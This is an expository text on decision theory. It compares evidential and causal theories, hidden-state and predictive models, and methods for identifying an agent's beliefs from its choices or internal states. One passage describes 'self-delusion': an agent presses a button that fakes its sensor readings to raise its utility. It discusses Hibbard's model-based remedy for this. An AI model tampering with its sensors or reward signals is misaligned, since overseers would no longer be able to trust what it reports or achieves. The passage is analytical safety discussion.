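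The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example based on what tobacco companies suggested in the 1950s, that smoking doesn't cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this, values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and thinks cancer has probability 0.8 given that they smoke and 0.2 given that they don't. If they treat smoking as evidence, it is worth −7 and abstaining is worth −2, so they should abstain. If they treat it as an intervention, cancer has the same probability, c, either way. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

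Leonard Savage's decision theory uses states of the world that the agent's acts don't affect. It needs only a probability for each state, so the belief function doesn't include actions. Suitable states can be difficult to find. The textbook describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she shouldn't study. Her mistake is to use "pass" and "fail" as states when studying affects which one occurs. If she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, she could use finer states: a 0.2 chance that she passes either way, 0.7 that she passes only if she studies, and 0.1 that she fails either way. The strongest argument for Savage's approach is that one ordinary probability distribution over states like these represents all her uncertainty.

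Richard Jeffrey removed the need to find such states. In his theory, the value of an act is:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × U(a, s)

The student can now keep "pass" and "fail" and use 0.9 and 0.2. The chapter *Decision Theory* presents this as an improvement on Savage, because the states may depend probabilistically on the acts. Jeffrey's theory needs a joint function that includes the agent's own actions, but it needs no concept of causation, and the value of an act is the same however the agent divides up the possibilities. David Lewis, who rejected the theory, called it "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" in the opening of *Causal decision theory* (1981).

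Lewis objected that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. It measures how glad the agent would be to learn that it will do a, and an act can be good news without improving anything. For example, abstaining from smoking is evidence that the agent lacks the gene, but it doesn't change whether the agent has it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it odd to give up smoking while being sure that smoking does no harm.

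Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, replaced the conditional probability with the probability that "if I did a, the outcome would be o" is true. This fits the way people weigh a major decision, but it can give the wrong answer when there is no fact about what would happen. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a chance to win $1 on a coin toss. If neither "I would win" nor "I would lose" is true before the toss, both have probability 0. The bet is then worth 0, so this version of the theory wrongly permits it.

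Lewis solved the problem with dependency hypotheses. Each one, K, specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts, and can include chances. An act's value is Σ_K P(K) × V(a, K), where the agent uses the same P(K) for every act it considers. The bet's value is then −$99.50, which is correct.

James Joyce's version is more general still. It moves the probability of each possible world to the worlds that would result if the agent did a. In the example of the boxes, half the probability is on "prize in box 1, open box 1" and half on "prize in box 2, open box 2". To evaluate opening box 1, Joyce's method moves the second half to "prize in box 2, open box 1", where the agent finds the frog, so the probability of a prize is 0.5. Conditioning on opening box 1 deletes the second half and scales up the first, so the probability of a prize is 1. Gallow shows that, given some technical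 assumptions, the versions of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce agree if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce.

The agent's function provides what the causal theories need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes a formula by Brian Skyrms that first weights the factors outside the agent's influence by their probabilities, and then weights everything else by its probability given those factors and the act. For a single step, with b as the belief state, this is:

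EU(a) = Σ_s b(s) Σ_(s',o) κ(s', o | s, a) × U(s', o)

In the broken button example, the four combinations of coin face and button condition serve as dependency hypotheses. Jeffrey's formula would use P(s | a) in place of b(s).

Treating an action as evidence or as an intervention makes no difference if the agent knows its own policy and chooses only on the basis of its history. For example, the smoker's gene could influence the choice to smoke entirely through a craving that the smoker notices. The craving would then be evidence of cancer, but once the smoker had taken it into account, the decision to smoke would be no further evidence, and both readings would favour smoking.

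The difficult case is an agent that is unsure of its own policy. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes two prisoners who think alike, each 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. A prisoner who confesses gets five years if the other confesses and none if the other stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets eight years if the other confesses and one if the other stays silent. If a prisoner treats the choice as evidence, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for staying silent. If the prisoner treats it as an intervention, confessing shortens the sentence by at least a year whatever the other does. The prisoners' shared way of thinking is a hidden cause of both choices, since neither can fully observe it before choosing.

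To treat its action as evidence about the hidden state, the agent needs a joint prior over that state and its own possible policies. It would need the same kind of prior in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted its choice. Causal theories don't need this prior to evaluate the present choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) proved that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. That supports the causal reading, but it doesn't address the evidential theorist's strongest point, that in the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of like-minded prisoners who stay silent usually spend less time in prison than pairs who confess.

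## Is the hidden state needed, and do sensations determine it?

The coin's face, the box with the prize and the smoker's gene are all hidden states. The agent can use its experience to test only the environment channel, P(o ‖ a), which remains after summing over the hidden states. If two functions have different hidden states but the same channel, they give the same predictions for every sequence of actions, so no experiment the agent can run will favour either.

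### Three worlds behind one channel

The coin under its cover is one world that produces the agent's readings. In a second world, the hidden state is simply the complete record of the agent's actions and readings so far. If the record is h and the agent takes action a, the next reading is o with the probability that the channel gives it, and the new state is the old record with a and o added:

κ(hao, o | h, a) = P(o | h, a)

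This world contains no coin, only a record and a rule for drawing the next reading.

A third world has a coin, but nothing random happens after the agent's first action. A hidden tape holds the list described earlier, which fixes how a toss at each step would land and which readings would be wrong. The tape is filled in at random before that first action, with the same probabilities as for the covered coin.

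Suppose the agent tosses, reads 1, holds and reads 1 again.

| | Covered coin | Record | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | the present face | all actions and readings so far | the present face, the step and the whole tape |
| Where chance enters | at each toss and each reading | at each reading | only when the tape is filled in |
| Probability of these readings | 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34 | 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 | 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34 |
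| What the agent now believes about the state | face 1 has probability 0.941 | it knows the state exactly | face 1 has probability 0.941, and the unused entries are as uncertain as before |

Agents with the three models expect the same readings, but only the agent with the record model is always certain of the state of the world. The worlds also differ, because the tape world contains a fact about how the coin would have landed if the agent had tossed it at the second step, and the covered-coin world does not.

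The record works for any channel in which later actions don't affect earlier sensations, so every such channel has at least one hidden-state model. Adding a second coin under a cover, where no action moves it and no sensor reads it, gives another model, and a third coin gives yet another. Ehrlich and colleagues state the general result that every channel of this kind has infinitely many transducers, which are machines that use memory to turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. A kernel κ with a prior b_0 is a transducer. They compare this to the help window on a website, where a person, an AI or a table of stored answers could all give the same replies.

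Learning doesn't narrow the choice, because candidates with the same channel always give the same probability to the actual sensations. If the agent starts with weights of 0.7 on the covered coin and 0.3 on the tape, it will keep those weights forever. A prior that favours short programs gives some hidden worlds more weight than others, but that difference doesn't come from the evidence.

All this assumes a fixed set of actions and sensations. If the agent gains a way to lift the cover, the coin model predicts that what the agent sees will usually match its readings. The record model predicts nothing about what the agent will see until someone extends its rule, and some extensions will turn out to be wrong. Experience can then distinguish models that used to make the same predictions, but infinitely many models will again produce the same larger channel.

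### States made of predictions

Since many hidden worlds fit the same channel, one can describe the agent's situation by what it should expect next, without postulating any hidden world. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed this approach, called predictive state representations, in 2001. Herbert Jaeger had developed closely related models a few years earlier.

The building block is a test, a sequence of future actions and sensations. A test succeeds if the agent takes those actions and receives those sensations. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, imagine an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. They insist that this table is not a model of the system but the system itself, since it contains every prediction and assumes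 nothing about what lies behind them. Here is a corner of the table for the coin:

| History | hold, 1 | toss, 1 | hold, 1, hold, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| toss, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| toss, 1, hold, 1 | 0.765 | 0.5 | 0.605 |
| toss, 1, toss, 0 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

In every row, the last entry equals the first minus 0.32 times the second. Every other column of the infinite table is also a weighted sum of the first two, with different weights. The tests "hold, 1" and "toss, 1" are therefore core tests: their probabilities determine the probabilities of all tests. The number of core tests is the rank of the table, which Singh and colleagues call the linear dimension of the system.

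To update the probabilities of its core tests, the agent needs only the definition of conditional probability. If it takes action a and receives o, the new probability of a core test q is

P(q | hao) = P(aoq | h) / P(ao | h)

and both terms on the right are weighted sums of the old core probabilities. For the coin, "toss, 1" always has probability 0.5, so the agent has to track only one number, the probability q of reading a 1 if it holds next. After a toss, q becomes 0.68 if the reading is 1 and 0.32 if it is 0. After a hold, q becomes 1 − 0.16/q if the reading is 1 and 0.16/(1 − q) if it is 0.

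In the earlier run of toss, hold, hold and toss with readings 1, 1, 0 and 0, these rules give the predictions 0.68, 0.765, 0.68 and 0.32. The belief update gives the same predictions using beliefs about the coin's face, but an agent following these rules needs no concept of a coin.

The table does not determine the number of hidden states. If a model has k hidden states, each prediction is an average of k numbers, weighted by the belief state, so the rank is at most k. The rank can be much lower than k. Adding a hundred coins that never affect the sensations would multiply the number of hidden states by 2^100 and leave the rank at two.

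Some systems have a small table but no finite hidden-state model. Singh and colleagues cite an example from Jaeger that has a linear dimension of 3, but that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. This is possible because the weights in a predictive representation can be negative, like the −0.32 above, whereas a hidden-state model has to build its predictions from probabilities, which can't be negative.

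A different construction, from Barnett and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities to all future sensations under every sequence of future actions. The paper calls each group a causal state and the resulting machine the ε-transducer of the channel.

Grouping can reveal a structure that no fixed stretch of recent history shows. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's simpler examples has no actions and produces 0s and 1s in which every unbroken run of 1s has even length. If the last ten symbols are all 1s, someone who remembers only those ten can't tell whether the run so far is odd or even. Yet that is all they need to know to predict the next symbol, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability after an even number of 1s and must be 1 after an odd number.

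For the coin, each causal state, like each belief state, corresponds to a particular surplus of 1s over 0s since the last toss. The agent can hold as often as it likes, so the surplus has no limit and there are infinitely many causal states.

The ε-transducer has more than two states for this coin because it must be unifilar, meaning that its present state, the action and the sensation together determine its next state. An observer who knows the state of a unifilar machine never loses track of it. The two-state coin is not unifilar, since after a toss and a reading of 1 it could be showing either face. The ε-transducer is the smallest of the unifilar machines that predict as well as the full history, and it is unique.

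An agent can therefore have a state that its sensations determine, as long as that state only summarizes predictions. Predictive representations and ε-transducers describe such a state in different ways. The coin's table has infinitely many different rows, one for each causal state, but its rank is two, so a single number q is enough to tell them apart.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that a model of the physical world should first identify hidden states and causes, and that prediction is a way to test and refine that understanding. Its example of a failure is a video generator that produces realistic futures but is useless for control because it doesn't keep track of hidden facts. However, such a generator will also mispredict what the agent sees after some of its actions. This is a reason to want the right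 channel, and any model that produces that channel would do. The practical reasons for postulating states are stronger. Designers usually know about coins, doors and mail, and find it easier to write that knowledge down than to list the probabilities of tests.

### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Histories can be grouped by different kinds of predictions, and Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three. A model of the environment predicts sensations given any actions, a model of the agent predicts actions given any sensations, and a joint model predicts the actions and sensations that will occur when this agent interacts with this environment. The groups of histories, called causal states, generally differ between the three models.

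They show this by connecting the coin to a simple controller that tosses the coin and then holds it. If the reading after the hold is 1, the controller holds once more. Then it starts again with a toss.

Three states are enough to model the controller: about to toss, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold for the second time. The joint model needs five. With a sensor that errs one time in five, they are:

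| Next action | Belief in face 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 | What the controller does after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| toss | makes no difference | 0.5 | first hold |
| first hold | 0.8 | 0.68 | second hold after a 1, toss after a 0 |
| first hold | 0.2 | 0.32 | second hold after a 1, toss after a 0 |
| second hold | 0.941 | 0.765 | toss |
| second hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | toss |

When the controller is about to toss, its belief about the present face can take several values, but the toss will erase the differences, so the histories that lead to those values all fall into one group. No finite number of groups is enough for the environment model, because it has to give the right probabilities even for an agent that holds a hundred times in a row, which this controller never will.

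An intermediate model, the restricted environment model, predicts readings for supplied actions, but only for actions that the controller might take at that point. After any other action, it outputs a failure symbol from then on. For the coin, this model has six states, the five in the table and one for failure. Baltieri and colleagues prove that merging states of the joint model and adding the failure state always produces the restricted model, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. No such rule connects the joint model to the unrestricted one.

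A model learned from recordings of an agent at work may not cover actions the agent never took. The five-state model predicts every run of the controller perfectly, but it can't predict what would happen after a toss and ten holds, a sequence the controller never produces. The model is small because it describes only this controller acting in this world, and a different controller would need a new model. An agent comparing its options needs a model that covers any sequence of actions.

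The difference between five and infinity matters less in practice, because both are counts for exact models. An agent that stopped counting when the surplus reached ten in either direction would need only 21 groups, and its predictions would almost never be noticeably worse. Baltieri and colleagues don't apply the distinction to any trained system, but they recommend it to researchers who look for world models inside neural networks. Those researchers would have to settle what the beliefs are about before asking whether a network's internal state is a belief state.

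### Two systems in feedback

Baltieri and colleagues start with an agent and an environment and join them. Ehrlich and colleagues instead start with a single stream of paired symbols and ask when we can read it as an exchange between two systems. They prove that we always can.

The proof uses Massey's product to split the probability of the stream into two channels, one in each direction. In each channel, later inputs don't affect earlier outputs, so a transducer can implement it. Connecting the two transducers in a loop reproduces the stream.

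A division into agent and environment is therefore easy to obtain. One could treat the odd-numbered letters of a novel as actions and the even-numbered letters as sensations, and the theorem would give an agent and an environment that together produce the text. Ehrlich and colleagues accept this, and say that whether such a division is useful depends on how complex the two parts are.

A good division into two systems makes beliefs simpler. If the systems' hidden states are independent at the start, an onlooker who sees everything that passes between the systems can update beliefs about each one separately, and the two sets of beliefs stay independent. This is because the kernel for the whole loop is a product of one term for each system, so each new pair of symbols multiplies the onlooker's weights for each system by that system's term.

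In Ehrlich and colleagues' main example, the first system has three hidden states and the second has two. The second system's state must also include the symbol it has just sent, which doubles its number of states to four. Beliefs about all twelve combinations take 11 numbers, but separate beliefs about each system take only two for the first and three for the second.

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether neural networks exploit this by training small four-layer transformers to predict the next pair of symbols. Training ran for 50,000 steps on sequences of eight pairs, with fresh data at every step. Because the researchers had built the two systems, they could calculate the exact Bayesian beliefs about each one and look for them in the network's activity. A linear function of the last layer's activity recovered the beliefs about both systems with an R² of at least 0.992 (1 would be perfect)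 on sequences not used to fit it.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. With the order of the two systems reversed, a network with random weights already gave an R² of at least 0.83, presumably because recent symbols carry most of the information and even an untrained network passes them on. Training removed nearly all the remaining error, but being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

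A second experiment addresses that objection. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the network's activity that encoded beliefs about one system with the corresponding part from an unrelated sequence, and left the rest unchanged. If the network relies on separate beliefs, its next prediction should be the one that Bayes' rule gives for this mixed pair. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and that one. Partial edits produced predictions close to the correct ones for the intermediate beliefs. This is good evidence that the network uses these beliefs to calculate its predictions.

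The edits didn't work everywhere. In two loops that included a third type of system, replacing the beliefs about one system or the other closed 74% and 90% of the gap between the prediction and its target in one order, and 69% and −41% in the other. The negative figure means that the edit moved the prediction further from its target. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Separate beliefs about each system take fewer numbers than beliefs about all combinations of their states, and the difference grows quickly with the number of systems. In a version of the game "telephone", several agents pass symbols around a ring. With three agents, beliefs about all combinations of states would take 728 numbers, while separate beliefs take 24. When networks were trained on this game with three to five agents, the number of dimensions their activity needed was within one of the number needed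 for separate beliefs.

The saving in dimensions disappears if part of the exchange is hidden. When an observer sees only one side's symbols, each symbol gives evidence about both systems, and the beliefs about them can no longer be represented separately. In one family of examples, representing beliefs exactly took about 8 dimensions when both sides were visible and about 22 when one was hidden. In the trained networks, the average number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activity rose from 16 to about 27, though there was no clear difference at 80%. An agent that sees less may therefore need a more complicated state, and so might an agent that forgets its own actions.

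These are small networks trained on artificial data with a known answer, and nobody has yet shown that a large language model keeps separate beliefs in this way. We also cannot use the method to determine which hidden world a network represents. If a linear formula recovers the probability b that a coin shows 1, another fits equally well and recovers 1 − b, which is the probability of face 1 in a world where the faces are swapped and the sensor usually reports the opposite face. If a network only predicts, there may be no fact about which of these worlds it represents.

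### Preferences about hidden states

An agent that cares about the coin can't treat two models as interchangeable just because they have the same channel. Suppose one face has a 1 painted on it, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the coin ends on that face. In one model the sensor is wrong with probability 0.2, and in the other it is wrong with probability 0.8. The channels are the same because swapping the faces turns one model into the other.

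With two actions to take, an agent with the first model tosses and then holds only after a reading of 1, as before. An agent with the second model also tosses first, but then holds only after a reading of 0. Each expects 0.65 from its own policy and 0.35 from the other's. At most one is right about the paint, and no reading can show which while the cover stays on.

The agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensations, since the channel already gives their probabilities. But then it will also want to interfere with its sensors. Give the agent a button that makes the sensor read 1 whatever the coin shows. An agent that wants readings of 1 will press it, and an agent that wants the coin on 1 has no reason to. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls this problem self-delusion, following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. (It differs from the self-delusion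 of an agent that takes its own action as evidence. The agent with the button can know perfectly well that the readings are false.)

In Hibbard's solution, the agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and sensations, then calculates utility from the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends the idea by comparison with people, who judge how things are going by their picture of the world rather than directly by what they see. It also points out that this utility must depend on the agent's entire history, because the inferred model does. New evidence can therefore change the agent's view of how well things went long ago.

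Connecting the utility to the model is difficult because the designer writes the utility before the agent has learned anything. The utility therefore has to be a description that the agent can match to some structure in whatever model it learns. Hibbard acknowledges that such descriptions assume something about the environment and that the approach won't work in every environment. For example, a utility for "the coin shows 1" would match nothing if the agent learned the record model of the coin, and would match the wrong face if it learned the model with the contrary sensor.

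Once the designer has chosen a model, the hidden states can again be dropped. For each complete history, the designer can average the utility over the hidden courses that could have produced it, weighted by their probabilities given that history. This gives a utility for histories under which every policy has the same expected utility as before. After a toss and a hold with two readings of 1, this utility is 0.941 under the first model of the painted coin and 0.059 under the second. The choice of hidden world is now part of the utility instead of the beliefs.

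The designer can't in general reduce the history to predictions of future sensations, as a predictive representation does. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove this with an agent that always receives the same sensation. The agent predicts that sensation with certainty whatever it does, so its predictions never change, but its actions may still change the hidden state and with it the reward.

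The main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and for putting it down at the other end when it has one. It can sense whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or between them, but not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten hidden states, since the agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load. The load never affects what the agent senses, so a predictive representation merges each pair of states that differ only in the load, and needs only five core tests.

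With the pairs merged, the closest approximation to the true rewards gives half a point at either end, whether or not the agent has a load. The best behaviour under those rewards is to walk to one end and stay there. Baisero and Amato found that this policy scored 0.6 on the real task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for acting at random. The agent's history contains the missing fact, because an agent that remembers visiting the loading end knows it has a load. The compression discards that fact because no future sensation depends on it.

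The problem affected 8 of the 63 standard test problems they examined. Their remedy is to store expected rewards alongside predicted sensations, and it matched the best policy in the six of those eight problems that they could solve. Someone still has to supply the rewards, which can't be worked out from the agent's sensations. In the corridor, the agent would have exactly the same sensations if there had never been a load.

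## What justifies ascribing such a function to an agent?

A designer who writes b_0 and κ into a program knows what the program is supposed to believe. Nobody wrote them into a person, an animal or most trained networks, so ascribing a subjective probability function to one of these requires evidence from its choices or its internal workings. With either kind of evidence, finding a function that fits is fairly easy, but showing that no other function fits equally well is much harder, as it was for the hidden worlds behind a channel.

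### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory, published in 1954, starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. The agent has a preference between any two acts, including acts that nobody could offer it. Savage's axioms require these preferences to be consistent. For example, states in which two acts have the same consequence shouldn't affect which act the agent prefers.

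Savage proved that if the axioms hold, there is a probability function π over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ_s π(s) × u(f(s))

The theorem needs infinitely many states, so the sum should be read as an integral. π is unique, and u is fixed apart from its zero point and unit.

The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between ways of winning a prize. Suppose the agent would rather win if it rains than if a lottery draws one of 69 tickets out of 100, but would rather win if the lottery draws one of 70 tickets than if it rains. If it considers the tickets equally likely to be drawn, its probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.70.

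### The same choices from different beliefs

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that the probability function in Savage's theory is unique only by convention. The theory assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which the axioms don't imply and no choice between acts could refute. Without this assumption, many different probability functions fit the same choices.

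Here are two ascriptions for an agent that bets on which face a coin will show after a toss.

| | Coin on 0 | Coin on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First ascription: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First ascription: utility of consequence c | u(c) | u(c) |
| Second ascription: probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Second ascription: utility of consequence c | u(c) | u(c)/3 |

Suppose an act has consequence c_0 if the coin lands on 0 and c_1 if it lands on 1. Its expected utility is 0.5 u(c_0) + 0.5 u(c_1) under the first ascription and 0.25 u(c_0) + 0.75 u(c_1)/3, or 0.25 u(c_0) + 0.25 u(c_1), under the second. The second value is half the first for every act, so the agent ranks all acts the same way under both ascriptions. Someone who sees only the agent's bets can't tell whether it considers the faces equally likely, or considers face 1 three times as likely as face 0 but cares a third as much about what it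 gets there.

The same method works for any choice of a positive number γ(s) for each state. It multiplies each state's probability by γ(s), rescales the results to sum to 1, and divides the utilities in that state by γ(s). The table uses γ = 1 for face 0 and γ = 3 for face 1.

This matters most when the agent cares about the state itself. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann imagined a man betting on whether his wife will survive an operation. Money may be worth less to him if she dies, so his reluctance to bet on her death could come from his beliefs or from his utilities. Savage replied that one could imagine the same consequence in both states, even if that meant imagining her dying and then returning to her husband in good health. This reply defends the convention but doesn't make it testable, because nobody can offer such a bet.

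More evidence doesn't distinguish the two ascriptions. Under both, a reading of 1 from the coin's sensor multiplies the odds on face 1 by four, which raises its probability to 0.8 under the first and 0.923 under the second. The second agent still cares a third as much about what happens on face 1, so the two agents keep making the same bets.

The two ascriptions can give different predictions once the agent also chooses actions. Grant and Karni show in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (2002) that someone who designs an incentive contract using the wrong ascription can lead the agent to act against the designer's interests. In the coin example, suppose the first ascription is true, the agent has just read 1, and it will get a utility of 1 whichever face the coin ends on. It is then indifferent between tossing and holding. Someone relying on the second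 ascription would value tossing at 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5 and holding at 0.077 + 0.923/3 = 0.385, and would wrongly predict that the agent prefers tossing.

### Karni's repair

Karni uses this difference to identify beliefs. The agent may receive an observation before choosing an action and a bet. The action can influence which of several effects occurs, and the bet pays money depending on the effect. In one of Karni's examples, the observation is a cholesterol test, the actions are diets and exercise plans, the effects are states of health, and the bet is an insurance policy.

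A strategy specifies an action and a bet for every possible observation, and also for the case in which no information arrives. The theory starts from the agent's preferences between strategies. With the coin, a strategy might be to hold and bet on face 1 after a reading of 1, to toss and bet on face 0 after a reading of 0, and to toss without betting if the sensor fails. (Karni's proof also needs a continuous range of actions, so the agent would have to be able to choose, say, any probability of tossing.)

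There are seven axioms. The first two require the agent to rank all strategies consistently and without sudden jumps. The others say more about beliefs:

- *Coordinate independence*: if two strategies give the same instruction after some observation, replacing that shared instruction with another one doesn't change which strategy the agent prefers.
- *Independent betting preferences*: how strongly the agent prefers one sum of money to another, given a particular effect, doesn't depend on what it observed or did.
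- *Belief consistency*: for any given action, the agent ranks bets in the same way when it has no information as when it must take the same bet whatever it observes. This makes its prior the average of its posteriors.
- *Trade-off independence*: the agent's trade-offs between actions and the rest of a strategy are the same whichever constant-utility bet it holds.
- *Conditional monotonicity*: its ranking of actions paired with constant-utility bets doesn't depend on the observation.

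A constant-utility bet pays amounts that exactly offset how good or bad each effect is in itself. Savage stipulates by convention which consequences are equally good in every state, whereas Karni infers this from the agent's choices. An action matters to the agent directly, through the disutility of taking it, and indirectly, by changing the probabilities of the effects. Only the indirect part depends on what the agent has observed. If the agent holds a constant-utility bet, the indirect part vanishes, so the agent's preferences between actions don't depend on the observation.

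Suppose the agent values money in proportion to the amount, regards the coin ending on 1 as worth an extra 30, and pays 2 to hold the coin. These are the values of its options:

| Bet | Hold after 1 | Toss after 1 | Hold after 0 | Toss after 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | 22 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Pays 30 if the coin ends on 0 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 |

With no bet, the agent prefers holding by 7 after a reading of 1 and tossing by 11 after a reading of 0. With the constant-utility bet, it prefers tossing by 2 after either reading, which is only the utility it loses by holding. An observer can therefore recognise this bet without knowing the agent's beliefs or how much it likes face 1.

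Given enough constant-utility bets, Karni proves that the axioms hold exactly when the agent ranks strategies by

Σ_x μ(x) × [Σ_θ π(θ | x, a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)]

Here x is an observation, a and b are the action and the bet that the strategy prescribes after x, θ is an effect, and v(a) is the direct value of the action. The utility u of a sum of money may depend on the effect. Each action has one joint probability function over observations and effects. The probability of an observation, μ(x), is the same for every action because the agent observes before it acts.

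This is a one-step version of the agent's function P(states, sensations ‖ actions), except that the sensation comes first. Neither function assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions.

The coin shows why the trick with γ no longer works. The second ascription divides utilities on face 1 by 3 and halves the value of every bet on a toss. To preserve the agent's choices between tossing and holding, it must also halve the value of every bet on a held coin. After a reading of 1, such a bet is worth 0.2 u(c_0) + 0.8 u(c_1), half of which is 0.1 u(c_0) + 0.4 u(c_1). With utilities on face 1 divided by 3, the ascription would need a probability of 0.1 for face 0 and 1.2 for face 1, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

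### What the repair still assumes

The argument works only if actions make a difference. Karni requires that, for every uneven choice of γ, there is some observation after which two actions lead to different average values of γ. If an agent believes it can't affect the weather, its choices don't provide this evidence about its weather forecasts, and the original problem returns.

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for an agent's influence over the events it bets on, and most consider it incompatible with Savage's theory. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) examines a simple case and concludes that the agent's observable behaviour needn't conflict with that theory. A good fit to Savage's axioms is therefore not enough to show that the agent has no influence over the events.

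The theory also needs enough constant-utility bets to match the value of any other bet. Such bets may not exist if, for example, no amount of money could make up for dying. And Karni assumes that new information changes the agent's beliefs but not its tastes. If a frightening test result made someone value money less, a person using the theory could mistake that change for a change in belief.

Tsakas (2026), in *Belief Identification by Proxy*, proposes a method that doesn't rely on the agent's influence. It adds a proxy, an event that the agent has no stake in once the original state is given. In Aumann's example, the proxy could be an earlier blood test. A bet on the test result that counts only if the patient survives compares sums of money within one state, so it doesn't matter how much the agent values money in that state.

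Suppose such bets show that the husband gives a positive test probability 0.8 if his wife survives and 0.3 if she dies. If he also accepts hospital statistics showing that 65% of tests are positive overall, his probability p that she survives must satisfy 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.65, so p is 0.7. The overall figure is needed because the two conditional probabilities alone are consistent with any p.

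Bets have a further limit for the agent with the covered coin, because nobody can settle a bet on the face while the cover stays on. The agent's choices can still reveal its beliefs about the face if it cares about the face, as in the table above, but inferring those beliefs requires an assumption about what the agent cares about.

### From "as if" to belief

Even a perfect uniqueness theorem would show only that the agent chooses *as if* it had certain probabilities and maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief are nor justify the rules that degrees of belief should obey. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems do not show that the constructed probabilities match the agent's degrees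 of belief.

The uniqueness holds only for a given decision rule. Suppose an agent has degrees of belief equal to the squares of π and takes their square roots before weighting utilities. It makes the same choices as an agent that has beliefs π and maximises expected utility. But for a fair coin, its degrees of belief in the two faces are each 0.25, which add to 0.5, so they aren't probabilities. Savage's axioms can't exclude this description because it fits the same preferences.

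Some philosophers hold that a degree of belief largely consists in a disposition to choose in certain ways. If so, the simplest description that makes sense of the agent's choices is as accurate as any could be, and there may be no further fact about whether the agent "really" squares its probabilities. Others want grounds that don't depend on choices. Easwaran cites an argument by James Joyce that derives the rules of probability from the aim of having beliefs close to the truth. Since that argument doesn't involve choices, it needs a separate account of how beliefs guide action.

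Karni's theorem therefore answers the objection about state-dependent utility, but not this more general one. It assumes that the agent has probabilities and uses them to calculate expected utilities, and then identifies what those probabilities are.

### Beliefs encoded in a machine

Someone who can inspect an agent's internal states has more evidence about its beliefs than its choices alone provide. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when the internal states of a machine can count as beliefs. Their answer covers machines that only receive inputs, and Biehl and Virgo extend it to machines that act.

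The machine has a set of memory states, m, and a rule for moving to a new memory state, m', when it receives a sensation. An interpretation of the machine adds three things:

- an interpretation map, ψ(s | m), which gives the probability of each hidden state s that memory state m encodes;
- an action function, α(m), which gives the action the machine takes in memory state m;
- a model kernel, κ(s', o | s, a), as before.

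The interpretation is consistent if the machine's memory changes in the way that Bayes' rule requires. For every memory state m, every sensation o, and every m' that the machine could then move to,

ψ(s' | m') = Σ_s κ(s', o | s, α(m)) ψ(s | m) / Σ_(s,s″) κ(s″, o | s, α(m)) ψ(s | m)

This is the belief update from earlier, with memory states in place of beliefs. The machine only has to end up in a memory state that encodes the right posterior. It doesn't have to contain the number 0.8 or perform any division.

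Suppose a machine remembers only the last reading of the coin. It has two memory states, and the natural interpretation is that a stored 1 encodes a belief of 0.8 in face 1 and a stored 0 encodes a belief of 0.2. The table shows the belief that Bayes' rule requires after the next reading if the machine currently stores a 1.

| What the machine does | Model | Required after reading 1 | Required after reading 0 | Consistent? |
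|---|---|---|---|---|
| always tosses | original coin | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| always holds | original coin | 0.941 | 0.5 | no |
| always holds | coin with a broken button | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |

If the machine always tosses, each toss makes the earlier readings irrelevant, so only the last reading matters. The same calculation works when it has stored a 0. If it always holds, a second reading of 1 should strengthen its belief, but its memory doesn't change.

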